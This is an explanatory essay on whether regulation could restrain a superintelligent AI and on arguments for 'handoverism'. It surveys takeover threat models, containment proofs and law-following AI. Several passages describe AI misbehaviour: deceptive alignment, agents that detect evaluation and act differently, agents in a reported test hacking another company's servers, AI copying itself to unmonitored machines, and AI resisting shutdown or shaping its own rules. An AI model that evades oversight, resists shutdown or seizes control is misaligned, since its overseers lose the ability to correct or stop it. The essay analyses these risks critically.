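# Could Regulation Resist a Superintelligent AI That Decides to Govern, and Should Control Be Given Up Now?

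## What it means to govern, and what regulation does

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and persuasion. Some people hold that if such a system set out to rule, no law could stop it. From this they conclude that regulating AI is a waste of effort, or even that humans should stop trying to stay in charge. In steps, the argument runs:

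1. No law could stop a superintelligence that decided to govern.
2. Someone may build such a system.
3. So regulating AI is futile.
4. So people may as well give up control now.

The first three steps make up the futility argument. The last step adds a handover, a deliberate transfer of governing authority from humans to AI.

The futility claim does not follow from the two steps before it. A law that could not restrain a finished superintelligence might still stop a company from building one, delay it, or change what it builds. The claim also requires that regulation can do none of this and has no other worthwhile purpose, such as preventing accidents with weaker systems. Thomas Knapp, a libertarian columnist, supplied premises of this kind in the Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won’t Stop the Singularity*, an opinion piece from the spring of 2023. If AI is going to surpass humanity,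 he wrote, "it's going to happen no matter what we do". He argued that some governments would ignore a global framework openly, others would evade it in secret, and the best evaders would enjoy the benefits of AI first. He also argued that regulators hoping for jobs in the industry would mostly protect the big companies from competition. These claims are about politics and enforcement, so whether they are true does not depend on how clever a superintelligence would be.

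The case for giving up control now needs further premises. Even if regulation were futile, engineering might keep a system under control, or companies might decide not to build it. And the certainty of a future loss is not by itself a reason to surrender early, just as a tenant whose lease ends in ten years has no reason to move out tonight. Advocates of early surrender would have to show that it brings better terms or that waiting makes things worse. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who said that nobody can stop superintelligence at this point and that he "cannot see any other option" than AI rule once it exists. He added that this was not his preferred outcome, only better than everybody dying. His resigned forecast gives no reason to transfer authority today.

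People reject the conclusion for different reasons. Some deny that anyone will build a superintelligence. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, sees no risk that one is coming. Others doubt the argument's first step, that intelligence alone would bring power over people. Supporters of a ban can accept that law would fail against a finished superintelligence and conclude that the law has to come before one is built. Still others think regulation may well fail but don't see that as a reason to hand over any control.

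### What counts as a superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in almost every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open whether it would be one computer or a network of them, and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". States restrain large companies every day, but since companies are not superintelligences in this sense, that tells us little about whether the law could restrain one.

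Others define superintelligence differently. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a lower bar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second test makes the first step of the futility argument nearly true by definition, since it picks out systems by their capacity to take power. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență* summarises a Google DeepMind analysis that sets a higher bar, requiring a system to outperform large groups of human experts. President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026),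 so in those documents the phrase just means AI. The futility argument needs something like Bostrom's definition, because it is far from obvious that a system that merely matched people would be beyond the reach of law.

Estimates of when a superintelligent AI might arrive vary widely. In the 1990s, Bostrom argued for its arrival in the first third of this century. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts' view that it could come as soon as 2027. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, a lesser milestone. Rost (2026) cites the survey in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* and warns that such answers change with the wording of the question. These estimates are enough to support the second step, which is only that someone *may* build such a system.

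There is no agreed threshold for superintelligence, and no general agreement that any existing system is one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood since 1859, which he found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's developers declared "full confidence" in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. No human yet fully understands it, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)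 pointed out that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* summarises, found that systems able to solve advanced problems in mathematics and science still make basic errors in multi-step projects and produce false information. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes seriously the possibility that skill at proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

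### Governing, influencing and automating

To govern is to have the final say over decisions that bind other people. In a city that pays a housing benefit, software automates a task when it calculates each household's payment from a formula the council adopted. A chatbot influences councillors when it persuades them to adopt a less generous formula. A system governs when it sets the formula itself and no councillor, voter or court can overturn the result.

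Many scholars use "govern" more broadly. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) opens with the claim that AI already governs and will govern more. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Lazar counts law, algorithms and even a parent's orders as means of governing, and nudging as a way of governing, alongside coercion and force. In this sense, a social media site's ranking system already governs its users. Lazar has a point, because private companies do set the working rules for much of online life where no statute applies, as he observes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). But in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) he also makes the distinction that matters for the futility argument. At present, some people use AI to exercise power over others, but if AI systems came to run vast areas of human activity, they would in effect be exercising power themselves. As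 long as a company has final control over its ranking system, a court can summon the company.

An institution can have the final say in law but not in practice. A central bank sets interest rates that affect everyone, but the legislature that delegated the job keeps the final say because it can watch the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that this arrangement depends on those who delegate and those who act for them having roughly equal minds. A superintelligence could reverse the relationship, since it would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it. A parliament might then keep its legal right to dismiss an AI adviser but never be able to tell when to use it, in which case the adviser would govern without holding any office.

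### Three routes to AI rule

An AI system could come to govern by seizure, by persuasion, or by a handover that people make through consent or habit.

In a seizure, the system takes control from people against their will. It might break into computer networks, copy itself to machines that nobody monitors, and gain control of money, infrastructure or weapons. A small part of this has already happened: in the summer of 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI hacked into another company's servers. Nearly all of these acts are already crimes when a person commits them, so the problem would be a lack of power to enforce the law.

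If an AI governs by persuasion, ministers still sign laws and voters still vote, but they do what the AI has persuaded them to do. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so a superintelligence in his sense would be very good at this. Researchers have begun to test in experiments how persuasive existing models are. The law treats persuasion quite differently from a seizure of power. Laws against fraud, bribery and threats cover some kinds of influence, but a free society does not forbid people from making good arguments.

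People may hand over authority without being tricked. They may consent openly, as when a legislature votes to let an AI system settle some class of disputes for good. Whether they should became a public quarrel in November 2026, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees favour ceding authority to AI. The company disputes that portrayal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. People may also hand over authority by habit, without ever making the overall decision to do so. In Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than its human competitors can. Human managers now only slow the business down, so its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Each act of delegation makes sense on its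 own, but if the same thing happens across the economy, and then in public institutions, people will have forfeited their authority without any machine rebelling or any owner wishing for it. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Ball detests the prospect, and says that many who expect it are resigned to it, while others welcome it.

The claim that no law could stop a superintelligence applies best to a seizure of power and poorly to a handover, in which humans make the decisions until late in the process. During a handover, a legislature could require, say, that a person approve every large transfer of a company's money. The handover might even happen through law, if the legislature voted for it.

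### How ordinary regulation works

Ordinary regulation consists of rules for people and companies, which authorities enforce through monitoring, penalties, licences and courts. It has five parts: a rule, a person or company that has to follow it, a way to detect breaches, a sanction, and force in reserve for anyone who defies the sanction. The force is mostly not visible, because a company pays its fine knowing that refusal would eventually bring officers to its door.

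The licensing of a medicine shows all five parts, and so does the bill from Sanders and Casar, which borrows the licensing model. The bill would require federal approval before deployment of advanced AI systems short of superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which said the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

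| Part | Licensing a medicine | Sanders and Casar's bill | Does it assume an addressee whom the state can find and punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No sale until a regulator accepts the evidence that the medicine is safe and works | No development or deployment of superintelligence | No, though without such an addressee the rule is only a text |
| Addressee | The manufacturer | Any "person or entity" | Yes: it needs a name, premises and assets |
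| Detection | Trial data, factory inspections, reports of side effects | A new federal agency monitors frontier systems, the most capable of their day, at every stage | Yes, for the most part: inspectors need somebody who must open the door and keep records |
| Sanction | Loss of the licence, fines, prosecution | A "corporate death penalty" for entities, up to 20 years in prison for persons | Yes: the addressee must have something to lose |
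| Force in reserve | Police seize the stock and arrest those who resist | Arrest and imprisonment; the agency also supervises the destruction of any superintelligence | Yes: the state must be the stronger party |

In neither case does regulation address the product itself. A pill cannot hide from an inspector or know that it is in a trial, which is part of why the trial is informative. An AI system may be different. Rost cites research on deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals during evaluation and then pursues others once it is in use. A superintelligence could evade inspection as a dishonest manufacturer does, but a court could not jail it or, in any ordinary sense, fine it.

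Rost adds a condition for any AI in a governing role that has no counterpart in institutions with human staff. The people it governs must be able to correct it or shut it down, and engineering must guarantee that ability because a legal right is not enough. When a government dismisses an official, guards enforce the decision by refusing to let him in, but an order to switch off a superintelligence would take effect only if the shutdown mechanism worked.

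Most of the bill avoids this difficulty because its prohibitions apply to developers, who have offices and bank accounts and can be deterred by the threat of prison. The futility argument is about a law that gives orders to the machine. Only the provision on destroying a superintelligence comes close to that, and it would work only while people could still carry it out.

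## The case that regulation could not stop a superintelligence

Suppose a superintelligence exists, its makers have lost control of it, and a parliament passes a law ordering it to stop. There are two main reasons to expect the law to fail. The system might be stronger than the state, and the threats that make people and companies obey might not work on it.

### A lead too large to reverse

Bostrom made the argument about strength in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central idea is what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world. He argues that whether anyone gains such a lead depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI takes decades to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, several rival projects will probably be close together at any time, and each can hold the others back. If it takes days or weeks, the first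 project to start may finish before the second begins. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, could make progress that fast.

A more intelligent system would still have to turn its intelligence into power. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, summarises the abilities that Bostrom thought would make this possible in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The system could hack into software around the world, manipulate people, make a great deal of money, plan better than any human and develop weapons that overpower armies. Critics doubt that intelligence converts into power so readily. But if it does, a court could not force the system to obey a ruling.

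A person could also hold this advantage. Suppose a superintelligence obeys the official in charge of the programme that built it, and Congress orders the official to give up control of it. If the official refuses, and the system can defeat both the police and the army, Congress has no other way to enforce its order. Alignment would not help, because the system would be doing what its user intended.

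Karnofsky's own argument does not need a superintelligence. He imagined an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asked how many copies its developer could run. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it could then run a huge number of copies. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second:

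10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time

That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy hardware for more copies.

Karnofsky took these figures, which are now dated, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need, and he assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives a newer estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at that speed would do as much in a year as 10 to 100 million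 people, so the two estimates are not far apart. Amodei adds that the physical world may slow the instances down. For example, thinking faster does not make a bacterial culture grow faster.

Karnofsky concludes that such a population could defeat humanity if it tried to and its members worked together. He assumes both conditions and leaves the reasons for them to other essays. The second condition is important for regulation because, if the systems of rival companies sided with their users, a state could use some of them to restrain others. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power is no help once AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. That is true, but the dispute is about whether they would coordinate.

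Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the case most starkly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI through training rather than design it piece by piece, so nobody can choose precisely what it will want. A superintelligence with aims of its own would use the world's resources to pursue them, and people would lose the conflict. They don't claim to know how, just as an amateur playing a strong chess program can't say which move will beat him but can be confident that he will lose. A legislature would have the same trouble, since it can't forbid an action that nobody foresees.

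In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more generally that people can make advanced AI safer but can never fully control it. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that off switches and sealed environments would protect people only temporarily at best. He puts the burden of proof on those who think control is possible, because he knows of no published proof that the control problem is solvable. The lack of such a proof doesn't show that the problem is unsolvable, and Yampolskiy himself writes that we don't currently know its status with any confidence.

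His standard is also very demanding. Because one failure could be the last, he counts partial safety as no safety. A regulator who cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 1 percent would fail this test despite doing an enormous amount of good.

Yudkowsky has been more careful about the word "impossible", in remarks that Yampolskiy quotes. He wrote that he had only ever used it to mean "I can't see any way to do that", not that someone had proved the thing mathematically impossible. The difference matters for policy because an unsolved engineering problem is a reason not to build a superintelligence yet, whereas a proof would be a reason never to build one.

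### Why punishment might not deter

Most people obey most laws without anyone forcing them to, partly because breaking the law isn't worth the risk. The economist Gary Becker turned this into a model in 1968. A rational offender compares the gain from an offence, *g*, with the sanction, *F*, multiplied by the probability of detection and punishment, *p*. In the simplest version, the sanction deters only if

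*p* × *F* > *g*

Suppose the gain is 100 and the authorities catch one offender in a hundred. Then *F* must exceed 100 ÷ 0.01, or 10,000. A state can often impose a sanction that large on a person, because people can lose their savings, their reputation and years of freedom.

There may be no such *F* for an AI, which may have no money to fine and no body to jail. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, considers whether making AI systems legal persons would help, and objects that such persons would lack "assets, conscience, or mortality". He gives the example of a self-driving car that is its own legal person. After a crash, the manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be meaningless if the car had no money. In Becker's model, *F* cannot exceed what the offender has to lose. If an AI can lose at most 500, a 1 percent chance of punishment means an average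 loss of at most 5, far less than the 100 it stands to gain.

An AI with goals would have something to lose, though, even if it didn't fear death, because it could not pursue those goals once it was switched off. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, lists the sanctions a legal system might use: barring an AI from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it, disabling it or destroying it. He doubts that these threats would reliably deter an AI, because its motives may be structured very differently from those of a person or a company. For instance, deleting one copy out of a million might barely set back the goal that all the copies share.

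A threat also deters only if someone can carry it out. A seizure of power differs from ordinary crime because success puts the offender beyond punishment. Even if everyone notices the seizure, *p* depends on whether the attempt fails. If a superintelligence had a 99 percent chance of succeeding, *p* would be at most 0.01, and *F* would again have to exceed 10,000.

Prison also prevents crime without relying on fear, because a burglar in a cell can't burgle houses. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it is the option left when an offender has no assets, no body and no fear of prison. For an AI, it would mean switching the system off, deleting it or cutting off its access to computers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act already requires mechanisms for safely deactivating AI systems, but calls the practical effectiveness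 of such measures debatable.

Kolt warns, however, that disabling an AI may become impossible in practice once its capabilities exceed those of humans. He adds that developers may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business. The law can do something about that reluctance, because it can still punish developers.

Regulators would also struggle to detect dangerous behaviour and to write rules that cover it. Kolt reports that current AI agents often detect when they are being evaluated and act differently, which makes the tests less informative. A superintelligence might also do great harm without breaking any rule. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws, with the goal of making the most profit legally. Schneier guessed that the AI would find new ways to exploit the rules, some of them beyond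 human comprehension. If so, even a perfect system of penalties would not prevent the resulting harm, because the AI would have done nothing illegal.

### What a mathematical proof rules out

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They based this on computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot work out.

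Their result rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. It would run forever if the tester predicted that it would finish, and finish otherwise, so the tester would be wrong about at least one program.

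Alfonseca and his co-authors ask for a tester of a different kind, which takes any program and input and always reports correctly whether running the program will harm humans. They show that anyone who had this harm tester could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, isolated from the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
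3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if *T* finishes. So it harms people if *T* halts, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Ask the harm tester about the new program. Its answer reveals whether *T* halts.

No tester can answer that question for every *T* and *I*, so no harm tester can exist either. Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will, and they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

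The theorem rules out a general procedure that gives the right answer about every possible program, but it does not rule out checking a particular one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have also proved that an operating system meets its specification. CSER adds that developers could, in principle, build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face but does not run arbitrary programs.

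Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, noting that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, while a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take account of the whole world. They may well be right that nobody could verify a system like that, and CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended, hard-to-predict consequences. But this is a practical difficulty, and the theorem adds little to the argument for it.

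The theorem also concerns a stricter task than a regulator needs to perform. By the paper's definition, people can contain a machine only if they have a method that blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. A licensing authority doesn't have to meet the second condition. It can refuse every system that the applicant has not shown to be safe, as medicines regulators do with drugs. This would turn away some harmless systems, but no theorem rules that out. Even by the paper's account, approximate checks could work with a small error rate, and no check is needed if a system is never built.

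A related theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, implies that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived. This is a problem for a law that uses the word "superintelligence", but lawmakers can set a threshold they can measure, such as the amount of computation used in training. This would be a crude measure of intelligence, but tax law and speed limits also rely on crude thresholds.

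### Building an AI that obeys the law

If threats don't work, an AI might still obey the law for other reasons, as many people do. Kolt contrasts two views of legal obedience. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes proposed looking at the law as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that people in a working legal system also use the rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, and the size of the sanction hardly matters to people who do this.

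"Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Kolt discusses the proposal as part of a wider field he calls legal alignment. One difficulty is that many laws assume a human mind. Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done, and most serious crimes require a guilty intention. Lawmakers could invent equivalents for machines, but a simpler solution is to design an AI to avoid any conduct that would be illegal if a human did it. Recent frontier AI laws in California and New York define some risks by the same test.

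Some evidence suggests that the approach works on existing systems. Researchers have tested whether AI agents engage in insider trading, deceptive marketing or copyright violations, and Kolt reports that simply telling an agent to comply with the relevant law can sometimes improve its behaviour. However, he cites unpublished work from his own research group and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The result is also weak evidence of how a system much more capable than its testers would behave.

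The central problem is that an AI that accepts the law as a standard and an AI that complies because it recognises the test will produce the same results. Kolt suggests that advanced AI systems might evaluate each other's compliance, but then people would have to know that the evaluators were honest.

Perfect obedience to the law might not be enough either. Schneier's profit-maximising AI obeys every law. Kolt also imagines billions of AI agents making rapid small decisions that are individually harmless but destructive together. He admits this worry is not entirely new, because the law has dealt for centuries with companies and governments that can do things no individual can, but he calls its record mixed.

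Still, law-following AI is an answer to the claim that law could never constrain a superintelligence. If developers found a reliable way to build respect for law into a system, the law would constrain it without punishment, and a legislature could order them to try. Kolt observes that legal compliance is not among the "hard constraints" in the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude, but he quotes Amodei as saying that every AI model could, in principle, have a constitution whose first section takes precedence over the rest. Kolt suggests that law could be that section. Developers would have to build in respect for law before the system escaped human control, because a superintelligence without it would have no reason to accept retraining just because the law required it.

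### Giving an AI something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein instead propose legal rights for AI systems. According to Kolt, they argue that private law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, would encourage mutually beneficial trade and make humans safer. In Becker's terms, an AI with property has something that a court can take away. An AI that earns income by trading with people would also lose that income in a conflict.

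How well legal rights for AI protect people depends on how strong the AI is. Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 60 to it, control of everything is worth 100, and a failed attempt to seize control would leave it with nothing. If the attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, it is worth 50 on average, so the AI does better by trading. At 90 percent the attempt is worth 90, and the AI does better by trying to seize control. Rights may therefore help while humans and AI systems are fairly evenly matched, and that period could be important. They offer the least protection against a system with a decisive strategic advantage, because it could take what people would otherwise have sold it. Such a system might still prefer to trade if a conflict would destroy much of what it wanted. It might also do so if it cared about keeping its promises, but then its values would be protecting people and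 the legal rights would add little.

Kolt also warns that the proposal could backfire. Legal recognition helped companies become powerful enough to shape the law for their own, sometimes antisocial, ends, and AI systems with broad rights could do the same. Chesterman's more immediate objection is that if an AI is legally responsible for its actions, the people who made it can avoid the blame. He thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and, for now, none should. One alternative he describes would let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name, so that a person or company is always liable. This keeps the threat of punishment on those it can deter, but it would not restrain a superintelligence that no longer answered to anyone.

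### When AI systems write and enforce the law

So far, humans have made the law and applied it to machines. Kolt's main argument is that AI agents will come to use the law themselves, by signing contracts and perhaps bringing lawsuits, and will also help to write, interpret and enforce it. Some of this has already begun. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national legislation, and some federal judges in the United States have used AI for research and drafting opinions.

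An AI that helps write the law may help write the rules that apply to itself. Kolt gives the example of an AI that drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules because strict ones would hinder its own transactions. He also points to Claude's constitution, which lists five Anthropic employees and several Claude models among its authors. The models wrote first drafts of some passages at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic still decides what goes into the document, so this is far from AI rule, but it shows how an AI can gain influence over its own rules without scheming to get it.

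The same few models might also do many different legal jobs. If the system that drafts a statute and the system that interprets it in court are both built on one company's model, they may share biases and make the same mistakes, which would make the second a much weaker check on the first.

AI enforcement could make the law stronger. If AI systems detected every offence, *p* in Becker's formula would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the sanction needed to outweigh a gain of 100 would fall from 10,000 to just over 100. This might restore deterrence for AI agents with modest assets, as long as the enforcers upheld the law. But Kolt fears that perfect enforcement would stop citizens from resisting an unjust law through civil disobedience, and that the authorities might not wait for a court hearing before punishing people who broke a law to challenge it. Whoever controlled the enforcers would have extraordinary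 power. A company could direct them to overlook its offences, and an authoritarian government could use them to crush dissent.

Law made by AI could also become impossible for people to follow. New rules might appear faster than anyone could read them, judgments might rest on reasoning no human understands, and the law might require precautions that only a machine could take. Kolt calls this danger legal disempowerment. People would still live under laws but could no longer understand them or help make them.

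The case shows a limit on rules that people apply after a superintelligence has escaped their control. It does not cover rules that bind developers beforehand, whether those rules require a working shutdown mechanism, require training in respect for the law, or ban superintelligence.

Many people who hold the strongest form of this case conclude that superintelligence should not be built. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that humanity may lose control of a superintelligence, but he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that one is inevitable, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of is either a handover or at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

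## The case for handing over control

Mowshowitz concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence. Others share his fears but expect someone to build one anyway, so they ask on what terms humans should give up control. Teslo wrote her essay after three weeks in San Francisco, where she found that many people see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. In the version she describes, humanity survives in comfort but no longer decides the direction of its civilisation. Both critics and sympathisers call support for this outcome "handoverism".

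### How much authority an AI would get

Teslo found few concrete accounts of how a handover would work. She starts with an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes several versions. As she reads him, he prefers one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

*AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (Parekh, 2026) places five versions on a scale that starts with human rule today: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo says that "God" is the fifth of Alexander's versions, so the list is probably Alexander's. The names give a rough idea of the versions. For decades Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it removed several elected governments. A Kemalist AI would presumably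 leave everyday politics to people and step in only when they endangered the constitution. President Claude suggests an AI in a familiar office, and a Parliament of Angels suggests several benevolent AIs that must agree. Political philosophers use "night watchman" for a state that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

The night watchman comes right before God, even though it would do much less than a president, possibly because nobody could dismiss it. The number of matters an AI decides doesn't determine whether people can take the authority back. An AI president with a four-year term might decide thousands of things, but voters would keep the final say. If nobody could switch off a guardian that only prevented catastrophes, it would have the final say on those matters permanently.

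Such a guardian might not stay limited, either. It might have to disarm armies to prevent a nuclear war, and control chip factories and monitor data centres to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. If it also decided what counted as a catastrophe, its powers would be as wide as it judged necessary.

### Better decisions would save lives

Governments make many decisions that lead to deaths when they go wrong, such as when to evacuate a town before a flood or which vaccines to stockpile. Suppose an AI's choices would save 1,000 more people a year than a ministry's. If the country keeps the ministry in charge for ten years because it prefers human rule, 10,000 more people will die than if the AI had been in charge.

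Proponents of handing over control argue that refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. In her Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei and others, though Amodei rejects her account of his views.

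A compromise in which the AI advises and a human can veto its advice improves decisions only if the human can tell when the AI is wrong. Suppose a minister and an AI disagree in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 90 of them. If the minister overrules it in 20 cases and picks them no better than chance, she will on average correct 2 mistakes and replace 18 good decisions with bad ones. Such vetoes do more harm as the AI becomes more accurate.

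This argument depends mostly on the premise that governing is like driving. People agree on what good driving is, since nobody wants to crash, and the passenger still chooses the destination. Much of politics is about choosing the destination, such as how much to tax inheritances or how much to spend on the old rather than the young. An AI might predict the consequences of each option much better than any civil servant, but no measure comparable to an accident rate would show that it had chosen the right one.

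The argument is much stronger where people agree on the goal, as with flood warnings. But there it supports automating a particular task, which a legislature could later reverse. Many of the promised benefits don't require authority, since an AI can design a cancer drug without the power to make anyone take it. Amodei objects to AI rule even if it would be more efficient, because he thinks it would sacrifice legitimacy and self-determination.

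### Those who delegate will win

According to the argument from competition, control could pass to AI systems even if nobody wants a handover. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI systems run the business and grows by 20 percent a year, while the other keeps human managers in charge and grows by 5 percent. After 20 years the first company is about 14 times as large as the second, and the human-run share of their combined business has fallen from half to about 6 percent, even though nobody at the second company has changed their mind.

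An OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He conceded that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but he thinks betting on the future of AI has been the best predictor of any organisation's success in recent decades. He wrote that organisations end up speeding up AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal.

Armies face the same pressure. According to Mills, Amodei told CBS in February that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. Amodei opposes AI rule, yet he thinks competition might make such weapons necessary, so the pressure is probably real.

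So far this is only a prediction. Advocates can turn it into a reason for giving up control now by arguing that a planned handover would be better than a gradual, unplanned one. While people still have power, they can choose which system to trust and set conditions. After decades of delegating decisions piecemeal, they would have little left to bargain with. But this argument only works if the conditions still bind the AI once it has the power to ignore them.

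The prediction assumes that nobody can change the terms of the competition, but governments often do. An airline could save money by flying passenger jets without pilots, but aviation authorities require all airlines to have pilots, so none gains this advantage. A government could similarly require human managers to approve certain decisions, so that companies that kept people in charge would not lose out. Such rules would be much harder to impose on rival states, which have no authority above them, so the argument is probably stronger for armies than for companies.

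Roon's observation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can make a fortune from AI, for instance by selling chips, without giving an AI the final say over anything.

### A guardian against dangerous AI

Suppose that 20 projects are able to build a superintelligence, and each has a 5 percent chance of building one that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

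1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent. Now suppose that the first project to succeed builds a superintelligence that stops all the others. Even if there is a 10 percent chance that this guardian is itself dangerous, people are much safer than they would be without it. Human inspectors could not take its place if they were too slow to find the other projects or too weak to stop them.

In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a similar system, which he called an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and hold back more dangerous technology until people understood it better.

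This argument is probably the most persuasive to people who dislike AI rule, because it justifies only a guardian and not an AI that sets tax rates. The guardian would have to stop catastrophes reliably, but it wouldn't need better values than people have.

But the guardian's makers would have to know it was trustworthy before giving it power. In the example, the guardian makes people safer only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 64 percent, and nobody knows how to measure that chance for a superintelligence. Alexander would let people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned, but a dangerous system that hid its intentions well could also satisfy them. Teslo doubts that anyone could determine this.

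The argument can also make the danger worse. A guardian AI has to be built before the systems it is supposed to stop, so every developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to hurry.

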